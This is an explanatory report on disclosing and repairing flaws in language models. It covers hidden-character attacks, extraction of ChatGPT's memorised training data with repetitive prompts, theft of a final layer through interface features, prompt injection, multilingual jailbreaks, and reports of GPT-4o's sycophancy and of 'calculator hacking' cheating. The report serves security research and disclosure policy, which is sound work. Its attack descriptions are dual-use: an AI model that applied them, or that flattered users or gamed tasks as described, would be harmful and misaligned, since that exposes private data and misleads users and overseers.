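Boucher's team had also told the makers of the language-processing systems about Bad Characters. It proposed several defences, including converting text to a standard form before the model receives it. More than two years later, Boucher reported "virtually no changes". The exception was Google Translate, which had become resistant to invisible and look-alike characters but not to direction characters.

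Within a few months, the same researchers found closely related flaws in compilers and language models and reported them to both industries. The compiler industry made many repairs and the language-model industry almost none. *Talking Trojan* (2022), the research paper behind the blog summary, uses the phrase "natural experiment" for Trojan Source when comparing companies with nonprofits, and vendors that handled reports themselves with those that hired a platform. The comparison between compilers and language models also looks like a natural experiment, and a more interesting one, but it is less well controlled because the team treated the two groups differently. It sent the compiler makers formal reports with a publication date, and later added a coordinator, CVE numbers and a website that had almost 39,000 visitors in two days. For Bad Characters, it only notified contacts at the companies,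 because it did not expect bounty programmes to accept a flaw in a machine-learning system. The makers of language models therefore faced much less pressure, which alone could explain part of the difference in repairs.

Boucher suggests several other reasons. Retraining a large model takes time and money. Data scientists, unlike people who build operating systems, mostly don't expect to ship urgent patches. Users expected less reliability from language models, the press wrote less about Bad Characters than about Trojan Source, and both the technology and its market were immature. He also describes a company's security staff and machine-learning staff each expecting the other to make the repair.

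The cost of retraining is the least convincing of these explanations, because the defences his team proposed work on the text before it reaches the model and need no change to the weights. A crude filter would, however, damage Hebrew and Arabic text that contains direction characters for good reasons. Unclear ownership probably mattered more, although the makers of compilers and editors could blame each other too, and many of them still produced patches. The main difference may have been that the compiler makers knew when the public would find out and expected people to ask what they had done.

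### Training data from ChatGPT

The next disclosure concerned memorisation, and it had a deadline and a single vendor that was willing to act. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text, and in the process it memorises some passages word for word. If a passage contains someone's phone number, anyone who can get the model to output that passage can read the number.

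On 11 July 2023, a researcher working on an unrelated paper noticed that a certain kind of repetition in a prompt made ChatGPT stop acting like a chatbot and produce unrelated text. By 31 July, the researcher's team had found that some of this text matched a public dataset often used for training. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports what the team did next.

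OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers couldn't check the outputs against it. Instead, they combined four large public datasets into nine terabytes of text and counted an output as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row (words or parts of words) exactly matched that text. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters, for $200 in fees. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

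These counts are probably too low. When the researchers searched the web by hand for passages from 494 outputs, they found matches for 150, but they had found only 70 using their dataset. They also estimated that a richer attacker could recover about a gigabyte of training data. That estimate is less certain because it depends on ChatGPT's memorisation following the same curve as that of a much smaller model.

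The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor, but they followed the usual disclosure rules and thanked OpenAI for working with them on the repair. They also sent drafts to the developers of the open-weight models they studied, because those models had memorised training data too. Those developers could train their next models differently but could not recall the existing copies.

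In early August, several other people independently discovered the same odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it publicly, but they did not realise that the strange text came from the training data. The exploit was therefore already public when the 90-day disclosure window opened, and only the explanation of why it mattered remained private. That probably still gave users some protection, since an attacker who thought the output was nonsense would have had little reason to collect it. People can easily stumble on this kind of flaw, because anyone with a ChatGPT account could type an odd prompt, whereas finding a memory error in a robot's firmware takes special skills.

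By the time the paper came out, the exploit no longer worked as published. ChatGPT refused the researchers' prompt when reporters tried it, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*.

### Blocking an exploit and removing a vulnerability

The researchers did not consider this a full repair. In a blog post, *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, they distinguish a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could attack, from an exploit, a particular attack that uses it. They compare ChatGPT's flaw to that of a website that runs text typed by a visitor as a database command. The owner can filter out one dangerous phrase, but attackers can get the same result with another. Removing the vulnerability requires rewriting the program so that it never treats typed text as a command.

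The exploit against ChatGPT was the repetitive prompt. The vulnerabilities were that the model had memorised training data and that unusual prompts could make it stop behaving like a chatbot. OpenAI could block the prompt with a simple filter or train the model to refuse it, but neither fix would remove the memorised passages from the weights. The researchers also expected that other exploits might look nothing like theirs.

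Nasr and colleagues had good evidence that the passages were still in the model. They took the 1,000 longest passages that the exploit had produced, gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed the passage exactly in only 3.5% of cases. Another OpenAI model, which had probably started from similar training but was not a conversational chatbot, did so in 75%. The extra training that made ChatGPT a polite assistant had apparently hidden the memorised text without deleting it. The comparison is indirect, because OpenAI had published little about how it made either model. But ChatGPT must have stored the passages, because it had produced all of them under the exploit.

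This makes a patch hard to judge from outside. Before the researchers found their exploit, a standard test had suggested that only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output was memorised, less than for any other model they studied. If a vendor tests its repair only with the finder's prompt, a good result may only mean that the filter recognises that prompt. Emerson's repeated failures to protect the passwords in its controllers show that conventional vendors make the same mistake. But other engineers can read Emerson's code to see whether the fault is gone, while nobody can yet read a list of memorised passages from a model's weights.

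*Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how engineers at Dropbox, which used OpenAI's models in its own products, tested OpenAI's first filter in January 2024. The filter blocked the kind of repetition that the November paper had emphasised, but a slightly different kind still drew memorised text from both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4, which the earlier researchers had not reported attacking. Dropbox informed OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI asked for 90 days, but it had widened the filter by 29 January, and it allowed Dropbox to publish on 19 March.

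OpenAI's five-day fix was much faster than the repairs to industrial controllers and pacemakers, but OpenAI only had to recognise one more pattern. The model's weights presumably still contained the memorised passages that Dropbox's prompt had extracted.

The Dropbox report also made it less clear which vendors should have been warned. Nasr and colleagues had sent their drafts to OpenAI and to the developers of the open-weight models they studied. As far as they knew, the ChatGPT exploit did not work on any of the other hosted models they had tested. Breitenbach and Wood wrote that their version also worked on other developers' models, including popular open-source ones, and promised to publish the evidence later. If they were right, the flaw was transferable, and some affected vendors may have learned of the new version only when Dropbox published it.

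### One layer of OpenAI's models

Unlike the others, the attack disclosed in March 2024 threatened the vendor more than its users. AI developers keep the weights of their best models secret, partly to protect an expensive investment. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that paying customers could work out some of those weights from the model's answers.

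The attack is based on the last step of the model's calculation. The model has by then reduced the prompt to a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. It multiplies this list by a large table of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token it knows:

scores = *W* × (the *h* internal numbers)

The model then converts the scores into probabilities, which it uses to choose the next token. There are far more scores than internal numbers. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, use between 4,096 and 8,192 internal numbers to calculate 32,000 scores. As a result, however many prompts a customer tries, the lists of scores can differ in at most *h* independent ways. With enough lists, the customer can count those ways and learn *h*. The customer can also work out *W* from the same lists, except for a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

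On the open-weight models the researchers practiced on, the calculated width was almost always within one of the true figure. They then recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they worked out only the width, for $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the full layer would cost ten times as much, but did not extract it, to keep the weights secure.

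In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the researchers admitted that they, like most people in the field, had dismissed such attacks as impractical. The final layer is a small part of a model, and they saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. They also knew of no immediate practical use for what they had taken.

Carlini and colleagues asked for permission before attacking any company's model. Permission matters much more for a hosted model than for a robot, which a finder can buy and take apart at home. The researchers received permission in time only for OpenAI's models. OpenAI confirmed that the widths they found were correct and asked them not to publish those of GPT-3.5. They agreed and deleted the data. They also warned every vulnerable service they knew of, and several popular services that were not vulnerable to this attack but might be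 to a variant. Warning this second group took little effort and could have protected a service whose flaw nobody had yet confirmed.

The researchers say they worked with the affected vendors to make sure mitigations were in place before publishing, and they don't mention a 90-day window. The publication date therefore depended on the repair. An unwilling vendor could use such an arrangement to delay publication for years, as happened to Google's researchers before they adopted deadlines. Here it worked well, probably because the vendors wanted to protect their own secrets. The team also included staff of both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which made those companies easy to contact. A long delay would still have been risky, because Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same flaw at about the same time.

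### Repairing the interface instead of the model

The attack relied on two features of the interface through which customers' programs send requests to a model. One let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and the other showed them the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Both had legitimate uses; for example, developers adjusted scores to keep a model's answers within a required format.

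Carlini and colleagues list several defences, nearly all of which have drawbacks for customers or the vendor. A vendor could remove the adjustment feature, or replace it with a simple list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack but keep some of the feature's usefulness. It could add random noise to the scores, though this might make the model less useful. Limiting the number of adjustments per prompt would require the vendor to track requests across all its customers, with some risk to their privacy. A vendor could also redesign the model's final layer so that the scores no longer revealed its width, but the researchers considered this inefficient.

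They also suggest forbidding customers from using both features in the same request. This would only mitigate the attack, which would still work but cost about ten times as much. Extracting the final layer of the smallest model would cost about $40 instead of $4, which is still too little to deter anyone. For the more expensive version of GPT-3.5, the estimated cost would rise from $8,000 to $80,000, and few people would pay that for a single layer with no known use.

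OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues say that the changes resembled their suggestions and prevented the attack or made it more expensive, but they don't say which company made which change. Customers who had relied on the restricted features lost some functionality, whereas the filter on ChatGPT inconvenienced almost nobody.

### Whether the remedies held

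| Flaw | What vendors changed | What stayed the same | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Characters | Google Translate began to resist some hidden characters | Nearly all the other systems | Still vulnerable more than two years later |
| ChatGPT's memorised training data | OpenAI blocked prompts that resembled the exploit | The memorised text in the weights | A variant got past the first filter about six weeks after publication |
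| The final layer of OpenAI's models | OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces | The weights and the way the model calculates scores | Little direct evidence |

Later research on memorisation mostly supports the warning that ChatGPT's filter did not fully fix the flaw. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract copyrighted books from four hosted models in August and September 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied when asked to continue a book from its opening words. In single runs, Gemini produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok produced 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers varied the request until one version worked. This took 258 attempts with Claude, which then reproduced 95.8% of the novel. GPT-4.1 took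 5,179 attempts and stopped after the first chapter, having reproduced 4% of the book.

These results are the most striking, but the researchers mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The models are also newer than the one OpenAI patched in 2023, so the results can't show that the old filter failed. But they show that two years after the ChatGPT disclosure, four leading vendors were still selling models that had memorised long texts and would recite them under the right conditions. OpenAI's safeguards worked best of the four in this test, but they only made extraction slow and incomplete.

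Ahmed and colleagues notified all four vendors on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems, and the researchers published anyway. By then Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application, but the researchers don't say that their report was the reason, and vendors often retire older models. Retiring a model takes its memorised text out of use, but this helps only if the replacement has memorised less.

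Results for open-weight models are more mixed. *Retracing the Past* (2025) tested several older extraction attacks on chatbot models trained to be polite and safe. One never succeeded, and the others recovered exact passages in less than about 1.5% of attempts. A new attack, which included some retraining of the model, succeeded in 2.8% to 6% of attempts, and in up to 18.8% when the researchers allowed a few wrong tokens. The models therefore still contained memorised text that the older attacks rarely recovered. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model on their own computers, and no vendor's filter can prevent it.

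The amount of memorisation found also depends on how it is counted. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) examined data from the later stages of training and found that exact matching missed at least nine-tenths of the text that models had memorised in substance. A filter that blocks only exact copies could have the same weakness, though this study covered a different kind of training data and its attack works only on open models.

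There is less evidence about the interface restrictions. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) mentions the theft of the final layer as an established result, but it is a theoretical study of simplified models and does not test the changed interfaces. Ahmed and colleagues had no access to scores or probabilities when they extracted books from models in 2025. This is consistent with vendors having withheld them, but the experiment needed only text, so it is weak evidence about what other customers could obtain.

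An interface restriction should still last longer than a filter on prompts, because it withholds information the attacker needs and doesn't have to recognise an attack. OpenAI could block only the prompt patterns it knew about, since nobody can list every prompt that might make a chatbot recite its training data. Hidden characters should be easier still to defend against, because Unicode is a published list and a vendor can decide how to treat each character on it. By this reasoning, Bad Characters was the easiest of the three flaws to repair properly, but vendors did the least about it.

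Carlini and colleagues doubted that even their own remedy would let vendors keep the information completely hidden in the long run. Customers want access to the scores. Other settings, such as the one that controls how random a model's answers are, might also reveal the same information through a longer series of requests.

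## Repairing a flaw in learned weights

OpenAI and Google responded to the attacks on their models by changing what surrounded the weights, not the weights themselves. That was understandable, because repairing weights is much less precise than repairing code. To fix a program, an engineer reproduces the fault, finds the line that causes it, changes the line, checks the result and delivers it to users. A team fixing a model has to take the same five steps, and the first four are harder. Delivery is easier if the developer hosts the model, but close to impossible if people have already downloaded it.

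### Reproducing and locating the flaw

A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer on one attempt and a harmless one on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They found that many prompts, including attempted attacks that the model nearly always refuses, have a small elicitation probability, often below 1%.

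If a prompt fails with probability *p*, a vendor who tries it *k* times has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of seeing at least one failure. If a fault appears once in twenty attempts, a vendor who tries five times has a 77% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing the fault would take 59 attempts, or 299 if it appeared once in a hundred. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and failures as well as the prompt, model version and settings. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) turned off the randomness so that each failure would repeat. That makes a flaw easier to study, but customers usually run the model with the randomness on.

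Locating the cause is harder still. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) attributes flaws in models to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so the reported prompt may be only a symptom. *Patcher* (2026) considers a backdoor, a secret trigger that someone planted during training to make a model drop its safety rules. A vendor can correct the model's answer to the reported prompt, but the trigger will still work in other conversations. Existing methods of tracing the poisoned data could not reliably recover the trigger, and methods that edit particular facts in the weights were often too narrow to help.

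### Seven kinds of repair

A vendor that can't find the cause can still reduce the harm. The table lists repairs roughly from fastest to slowest. The times for the filter, the instructions and the rollback come from dated cases, and the others are estimates.

| Repair | Time | Cost and side effects | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on inputs or outputs | Hours to days | Cheap, but can block harmless requests | The flaw itself, for any wording the filter misses |
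| Changed instructions to the model | Hours | Almost free, but can alter unrelated answers | The weights, and the model may not follow the instructions |
| Restricted tool or interface | Days to weeks | Customers lose a feature | The model's error, though it can do less damage |
| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day | Customers lose the newer version's improvements | Any flaw that the earlier version shares |
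| Further training | Weeks | Computing and testing, with possible damage to other behaviour | Often some variants of the flaw |
| Full retraining | Months | Millions of dollars, and possibly new flaws | Anything that the same data and methods produce again |
| Withdrawal | Quick to carry out, but usually a last resort | Customers lose the model | Copies that the vendor doesn't control |

Filters miss reworded attacks, as Dropbox's engineers found with OpenAI's first filter. In December 2025, David C gave the same warning about prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model will read, such as a CV containing an instruction for a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate.

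A vendor can also change a model's instructions quickly, but a plain instruction may do very little. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model to generate safe responses reduced toxic output only marginally. A learned prefix, a block of 50 artificial tokens trained to make the model imitate a safer one, worked much better. For one Llama 2 model, the prefix added 0.003% to the number of weights, so a vendor could send it to customers like a software patch. But training the prefix requires a safer model to imitate, and anyone with an open-weight copy can leave the prefix out.

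David C prefers to restrict what the model can do. He recommends assuming that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and limiting the consequences with ordinary code. A model reading a stranger's email, for example, should have no more privileges than the stranger. This restriction leaves the weights unchanged, but engineers can check it like any other code. It also makes the assistant less useful, since people want it to act on their email as well as read it.

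Further training changes the weights, but it can also damage behaviour it was not meant to change. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a competition to protect an image classifier against subtly altered pictures. The winning entry trained on more than a billion additional images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time.

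Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, provide a way to judge such a trade. If an attack does the same harm as an ordinary mistake, a hardened model is worth having only when

accuracy lost < original accuracy × share of inputs that are attacks

By this rule, losing 17 points from 79% would make sense only if more than a fifth of all inputs were attacks. The true threshold is higher, because the rule assumes that the hardened model stops every attack and ignores the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to over 1,000 times the usual. A smaller share of attacks could justify the loss if a successful attack is far more harmful than a mistake, as it would be in a weapon or a bank. For most companies, Raff and colleagues recommend designing the rest of the system to limit the damage from attacks.

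Vendors seldom retrain a model from scratch to remove one flaw. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 and could have corrected the training data and retrained the model, but according to Lohn and Hoffman it decided that the bug didn't justify the estimated cost of $4.6 million. Vendors more often leave the repair for the next model. Arif and colleagues put major releases at one or two a year, though smaller updates can come much faster.

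### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives unusually exact dates for two of these repairs. From 24 to 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a Tuesday post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users had the old version back and that paid users would follow,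 hopefully the same day. OpenAI had released a faulty update to a product with about 500 million users and largely withdrawn it in five days, far faster than any controller or pacemaker vendor had fixed a flaw.

The rollback worked because the fault was new. It could not have removed ChatGPT's memorised training data, which earlier versions presumably contained too. Users also lost whatever the update had improved, and the rollback did not reveal the fault's cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together caused sycophancy. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

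OpenAI's tests before release had missed the sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. A vendor checking a repair can be misled in the same way if its tests don't cover the behaviour that the repair has made worse. This was also a fairly easy case, since no attacker was trying to bring the sycophancy back.

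### How well repairs hold

Canesse and colleagues measured how repairing a model's dangerous answer to one prompt affects its answers to similar prompts. For each of four small open-weight models, they took 50 prompts that had drawn dangerous answers from it. They applied four experimental methods that steer a model's internal calculations while it runs, without changing its weights. For each original prompt, they tried 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless prompts with similar wording or structure.

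Before the repairs, the models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts and answered at least 97% of the harmless ones. Afterwards they refused between 58% and 96% of the harmful prompts, so every method let some variants through. In the best result, the model refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and answered 94.2% of the harmless ones. In the worst case, the model answered only 28% of the harmless prompts. One method made two of the models refuse an additional 22% and 26% of harmless prompts, while their scores on a standard knowledge test fell by about half a point or less. A vendor that relied on the knowledge test would have missed nearly all of this damage.

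Repairs can also last, though perhaps only when a vendor builds them into a new generation of models. In 2023 researchers reported that they could get past GPT-4's safety training 79% of the time by using languages with little training data. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested late-2025 models for the same weakness. GPT-5.1 was still less safe in Hausa than in English, by 14.6 percentage points, but Claude 4.5 Opus was safer in Hausa. Gemini 3 Pro was about equally safe in both only because it did badly in every language. The 2025 researchers suspect that vendors had used the earlier findings as training material. If so, publication led to a repair in at least one vendor's model, but the repair took about two years and varied across vendors.

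### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose that a vendor runs 3,000 test prompts on a repaired model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^3000, which is below 5% for any *p* above about 0.1%. The vendor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. For *n* clean trials the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

which is the same rule of three that gave a rough limit on attacks against pacemakers. A rate of 0.1% would still produce 10,000 failures in ten million attempts. The real number could be zero, but the test can't tell the difference.

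Small tests can't rule out frequent failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, and 5.8% after 50, at 95% confidence. According to Jones and colleagues, a typical evaluation contains hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight sets of safety tests against this kind of limit and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. One widely used set has 520 prompts. If a vendor says it has halved a failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, passing all 520 barely supports the claim, because that result is 77% as likely at the old rate as at the new one. Kaur works for a security company that may benefit from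 doubts about existing tests, but the arithmetic is standard.

The limit of 3/*n* also depends on conditions that a vendor can easily violate. The trials must be independent, which 3,000 rewordings of one prompt are not. The grader must recognise failures. If an automatic grader misses half of them, the limit doubles. The test prompts must resemble those that users will send.

OpenAI has tried to meet the last condition by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave a new model the opening part of past ChatGPT conversations and counted how often it misbehaved in its next reply. Their predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the rate they measured after release. But they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a form of cheating they call calculator hacking, and the real figure was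 35.2, about 20 times higher. Although the prompts were realistic, the simulation did not reproduce the model's working environment closely enough, which was probably the main cause of the error.

The same statistics apply to ordinary programs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes about three billion clean runs to show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs. But engineers can sometimes prove that most of a program's inputs are safe and test only the rest. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the expected inputs, about three million clean runs on the remainder are enough. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

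All of this concerns failures that happen by chance, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Someone who finds one prompt that works can send it repeatedly, so a model that fails on one prompt in a billion may fail on nearly every prompt from that person. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reportedly stopped almost every attack. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

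A skilled attempt to break the repair is therefore better evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose a team of testers can break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten. A single failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. The finder who reported the flaw is an obvious person to ask to test the repair, and careful software vendors already do this.

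Jones and colleagues offer another partial workaround. They measure how close each test prompt comes to failing, instead of only whether it failed, and extrapolate to a larger number of prompts. From 900 prompts they forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts.

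### Why one patch does not reach every model

A transferable flaw is one that the same input triggers in models from several developers. Each developer has to repair its own weights, whereas the maintainers of a shared software library can release one correction for every product that uses it. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attacks often transfer between models with different designs and training data, and that researchers still poorly understand when and why.

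Many attacks don't transfer well between models, though. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports on inputs developed on a small Qwen model. They succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on a larger Qwen model, and 1.9% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the collection that Canesse and colleagues built from eight models, 68 prompts were listed as failures for two or more models and 241 for only one. These counts probably understate the overlap, because the researchers kept only 50 failures per model.

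Shared training data can be a better guide than a shared developer to which models share a flaw. *ThinkTrap* (2025) found that its attack transferred poorly between models of the same family but well between models further trained on the same dataset. A vendor may not know who else used that dataset, much as the owners of many controllers did not know that their devices contained the ProConOS runtime.

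Fine-tuned versions of a model cause a similar difficulty. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models, which means training them further for their own purposes. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested five models that came from the same Llama 2 chatbot, and attacks developed on one had moderate but consistent success on the others. If the original developer corrects its model, the fine-tuned versions don't change. Their owners would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model, which could undo the repair. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that even harmless fine-tuning can erode safety training, and that no certificate reliably shows that a model is still safe afterwards.

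The developer of an open-weight model can't switch off the old copies either. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) suggests how slowly their owners might replace them. It tracked publicly accessible servers running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. For each of five security fixes, it identified servers running a version older than the fix. By February 2026, between 0.43% and 2.90% of these had upgraded at the same address, although the tracking had lasted almost a year for three of the fixes. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and some of these may have upgraded at a new address. For each fix, hundreds of new servers had also appeared running versions that predated it.

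These figures concern the program that runs the models, not the weights, and people who leave a server open to the internet are probably more careless than most. But an owner has even less reason to replace weights, because a corrected model may behave differently and break the owner's product. Someone who wants the flaw will also keep the old copy.

### CSET's four differences, four years later

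Lohn and Hoffman foresaw several of these difficulties in 2022. They listed four ways in which flaws in machine learning tend to differ from flaws in ordinary software. Later evidence supports some of these differences better than others.

Lohn and Hoffman expected patches to be difficult, partial and expensive, which is still true of changes to the weights. They also expected fixes to be slower, but OpenAI's filter and rollback showed that this was wrong for many hosted models. Most of the quick repairs are mitigations, though, and they had recommended that disclosures emphasise mitigations over patches.

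Lohn and Hoffman's prediction that many systems would be inherently vulnerable has held up best. David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a language model only predicts the next token and does not firmly separate instructions from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, also lists theoretical limits on robustness among the field's main challenges. Lohn and Hoffman added that protecting a model against one attack could expose it to another. *Safety Paradox* (2026) found an example in tests on 30 open-source models and several leading commercial systems, where stronger safety training left models more open to a particular kind of attack. The study used one set of test prompts and did not fully cover the safeguards that vendors place around their models.

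Lohn and Hoffman also thought that flaws would often be specific to one user, because systems such as speech recognition adapt to the person using them. This prediction fits hosted chatbots poorly, because they normally run the same weights for everyone. Fine-tuned models differ from one another, but their main problem is the flaws they share. The prediction may become more relevant as chatbots remember more about their users. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, so two people could get different faults from the same weights.

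The last difference, that demonstration exploits for machine learning are less useful to attackers, has held up least well. Lohn and Hoffman were thinking mainly of image recognition, where a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from a camera fails if a single frame from the wrong angle reveals the launcher. Someone attacking a chatbot can retry easily and needs to succeed only once, and the 2023 exploit against ChatGPT worked on the public product at little cost. Exploits can still be brittle in that they fail on other developers' models. But Lohn and Hoffman relied on this difference to argue that publishing exploits was less risky for machine learning than for software, and that argument is now much weaker.

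### Whether old controllers were just as hard to patch

Musser and colleagues acknowledged that they were contrasting AI flaws with those in familiar software, such as operating systems and applications, and that flaws in industrial controllers and hardware might not differ from AI flaws in the same ways. This caveat has considerable merit, because owners of controllers could wait years for a patch, products that were insecure by design had no error to correct, and most of St. Jude's heart implants still had old firmware in 2020. Lohn and Hoffman compared models to Windows XP, which many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, kept using after it stopped receiving patches.

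Patches for ordinary software are also less dependable than the comparison with models suggests. *X.js* (2026) found 94 advisories for JavaScript packages in which the demonstration exploit still worked on the version listed as patched. Some advisories may have named the wrong version, but two packages, each downloaded more than 500,000 times a week, were still vulnerable in their latest release. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) names three widely used Python packages, PyYAML, Pillow and Django, whose incomplete fixes led to new CVE numbers. *Okara* (2026) followed 100 Android apps with a weakness in their encrypted connections and found that in 39% of cases the weakness came back after a fix.

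Delivering a fix can also be slow, even for a company with Google's resources. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long fixes to Linux, which Android is built on, took to reach Google's Pixel phones. The median was 181 days, and in seven of eight cases the phone was still unpatched after 90 days. Judged by delivery time, a hosted model is one of the easiest products to update.

Slow delivery and failed patches, then, are not unique to AI. The more important difference is whether anyone knows how to repair the flaw completely. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, objects to the common reply that no security fix is perfect. SQL injection, the website flaw to which researchers had compared ChatGPT's memorisation, has a standard remedy that keeps visitors' text separate from database commands. A programmer who applies it wrongly can correct the mistake and restore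 full protection. A defence against prompt injection that stops 99% of attacks never provides full protection, and attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

The flaw in controllers that accept commands from anyone is closer to SQL injection than to prompt injection, because engineers have known for decades how to make a machine check who is sending a command. The obstacles were cost, old equipment and customers who didn't want the change. A utility can remove the flaw by buying a controller with proper authentication, whereas a company that replaces its language model with a newer one still has a model that can treat data as instructions.

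## Where outsiders can report a model flaw and what vendors accept

A vendor can often reduce the harm from a model flaw that it can't remove, but someone at the company first has to accept the report. In 2021 Boucher's team expected bounty programmes to reject a flaw in a machine-learning system, so it didn't send them Bad Characters. Many vendors still don't tell finders whether they would accept a report of such a flaw.

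### What 264 vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products depend heavily on AI. They took the companies from lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. Their data run to August 2025. For 96 of the companies (36%), they found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address for security. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in a policy. Among companies that supply models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel.

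Piao and colleagues sort the 264 vendors into three profiles. They call 46 of them (17%) proactive because these vendors tell finders how to report AI flaws or which ones they want. Another 115 (44%) are silent, meaning they accept security reports but don't mention AI. The remaining 103 (39%) are restrictive, but only seven of these explicitly refuse reports about AI. The label is harsh for the other 96, which have no reporting channel, since many are probably young firms that haven't set one up. Silent vendors may still accept reports about AI. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has patched a prompt-injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI.

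The study also counted how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded particular kinds of flaw. Model extraction means copying all or part of a model, as in the theft of the final layer of OpenAI's models. Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety rules, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
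|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
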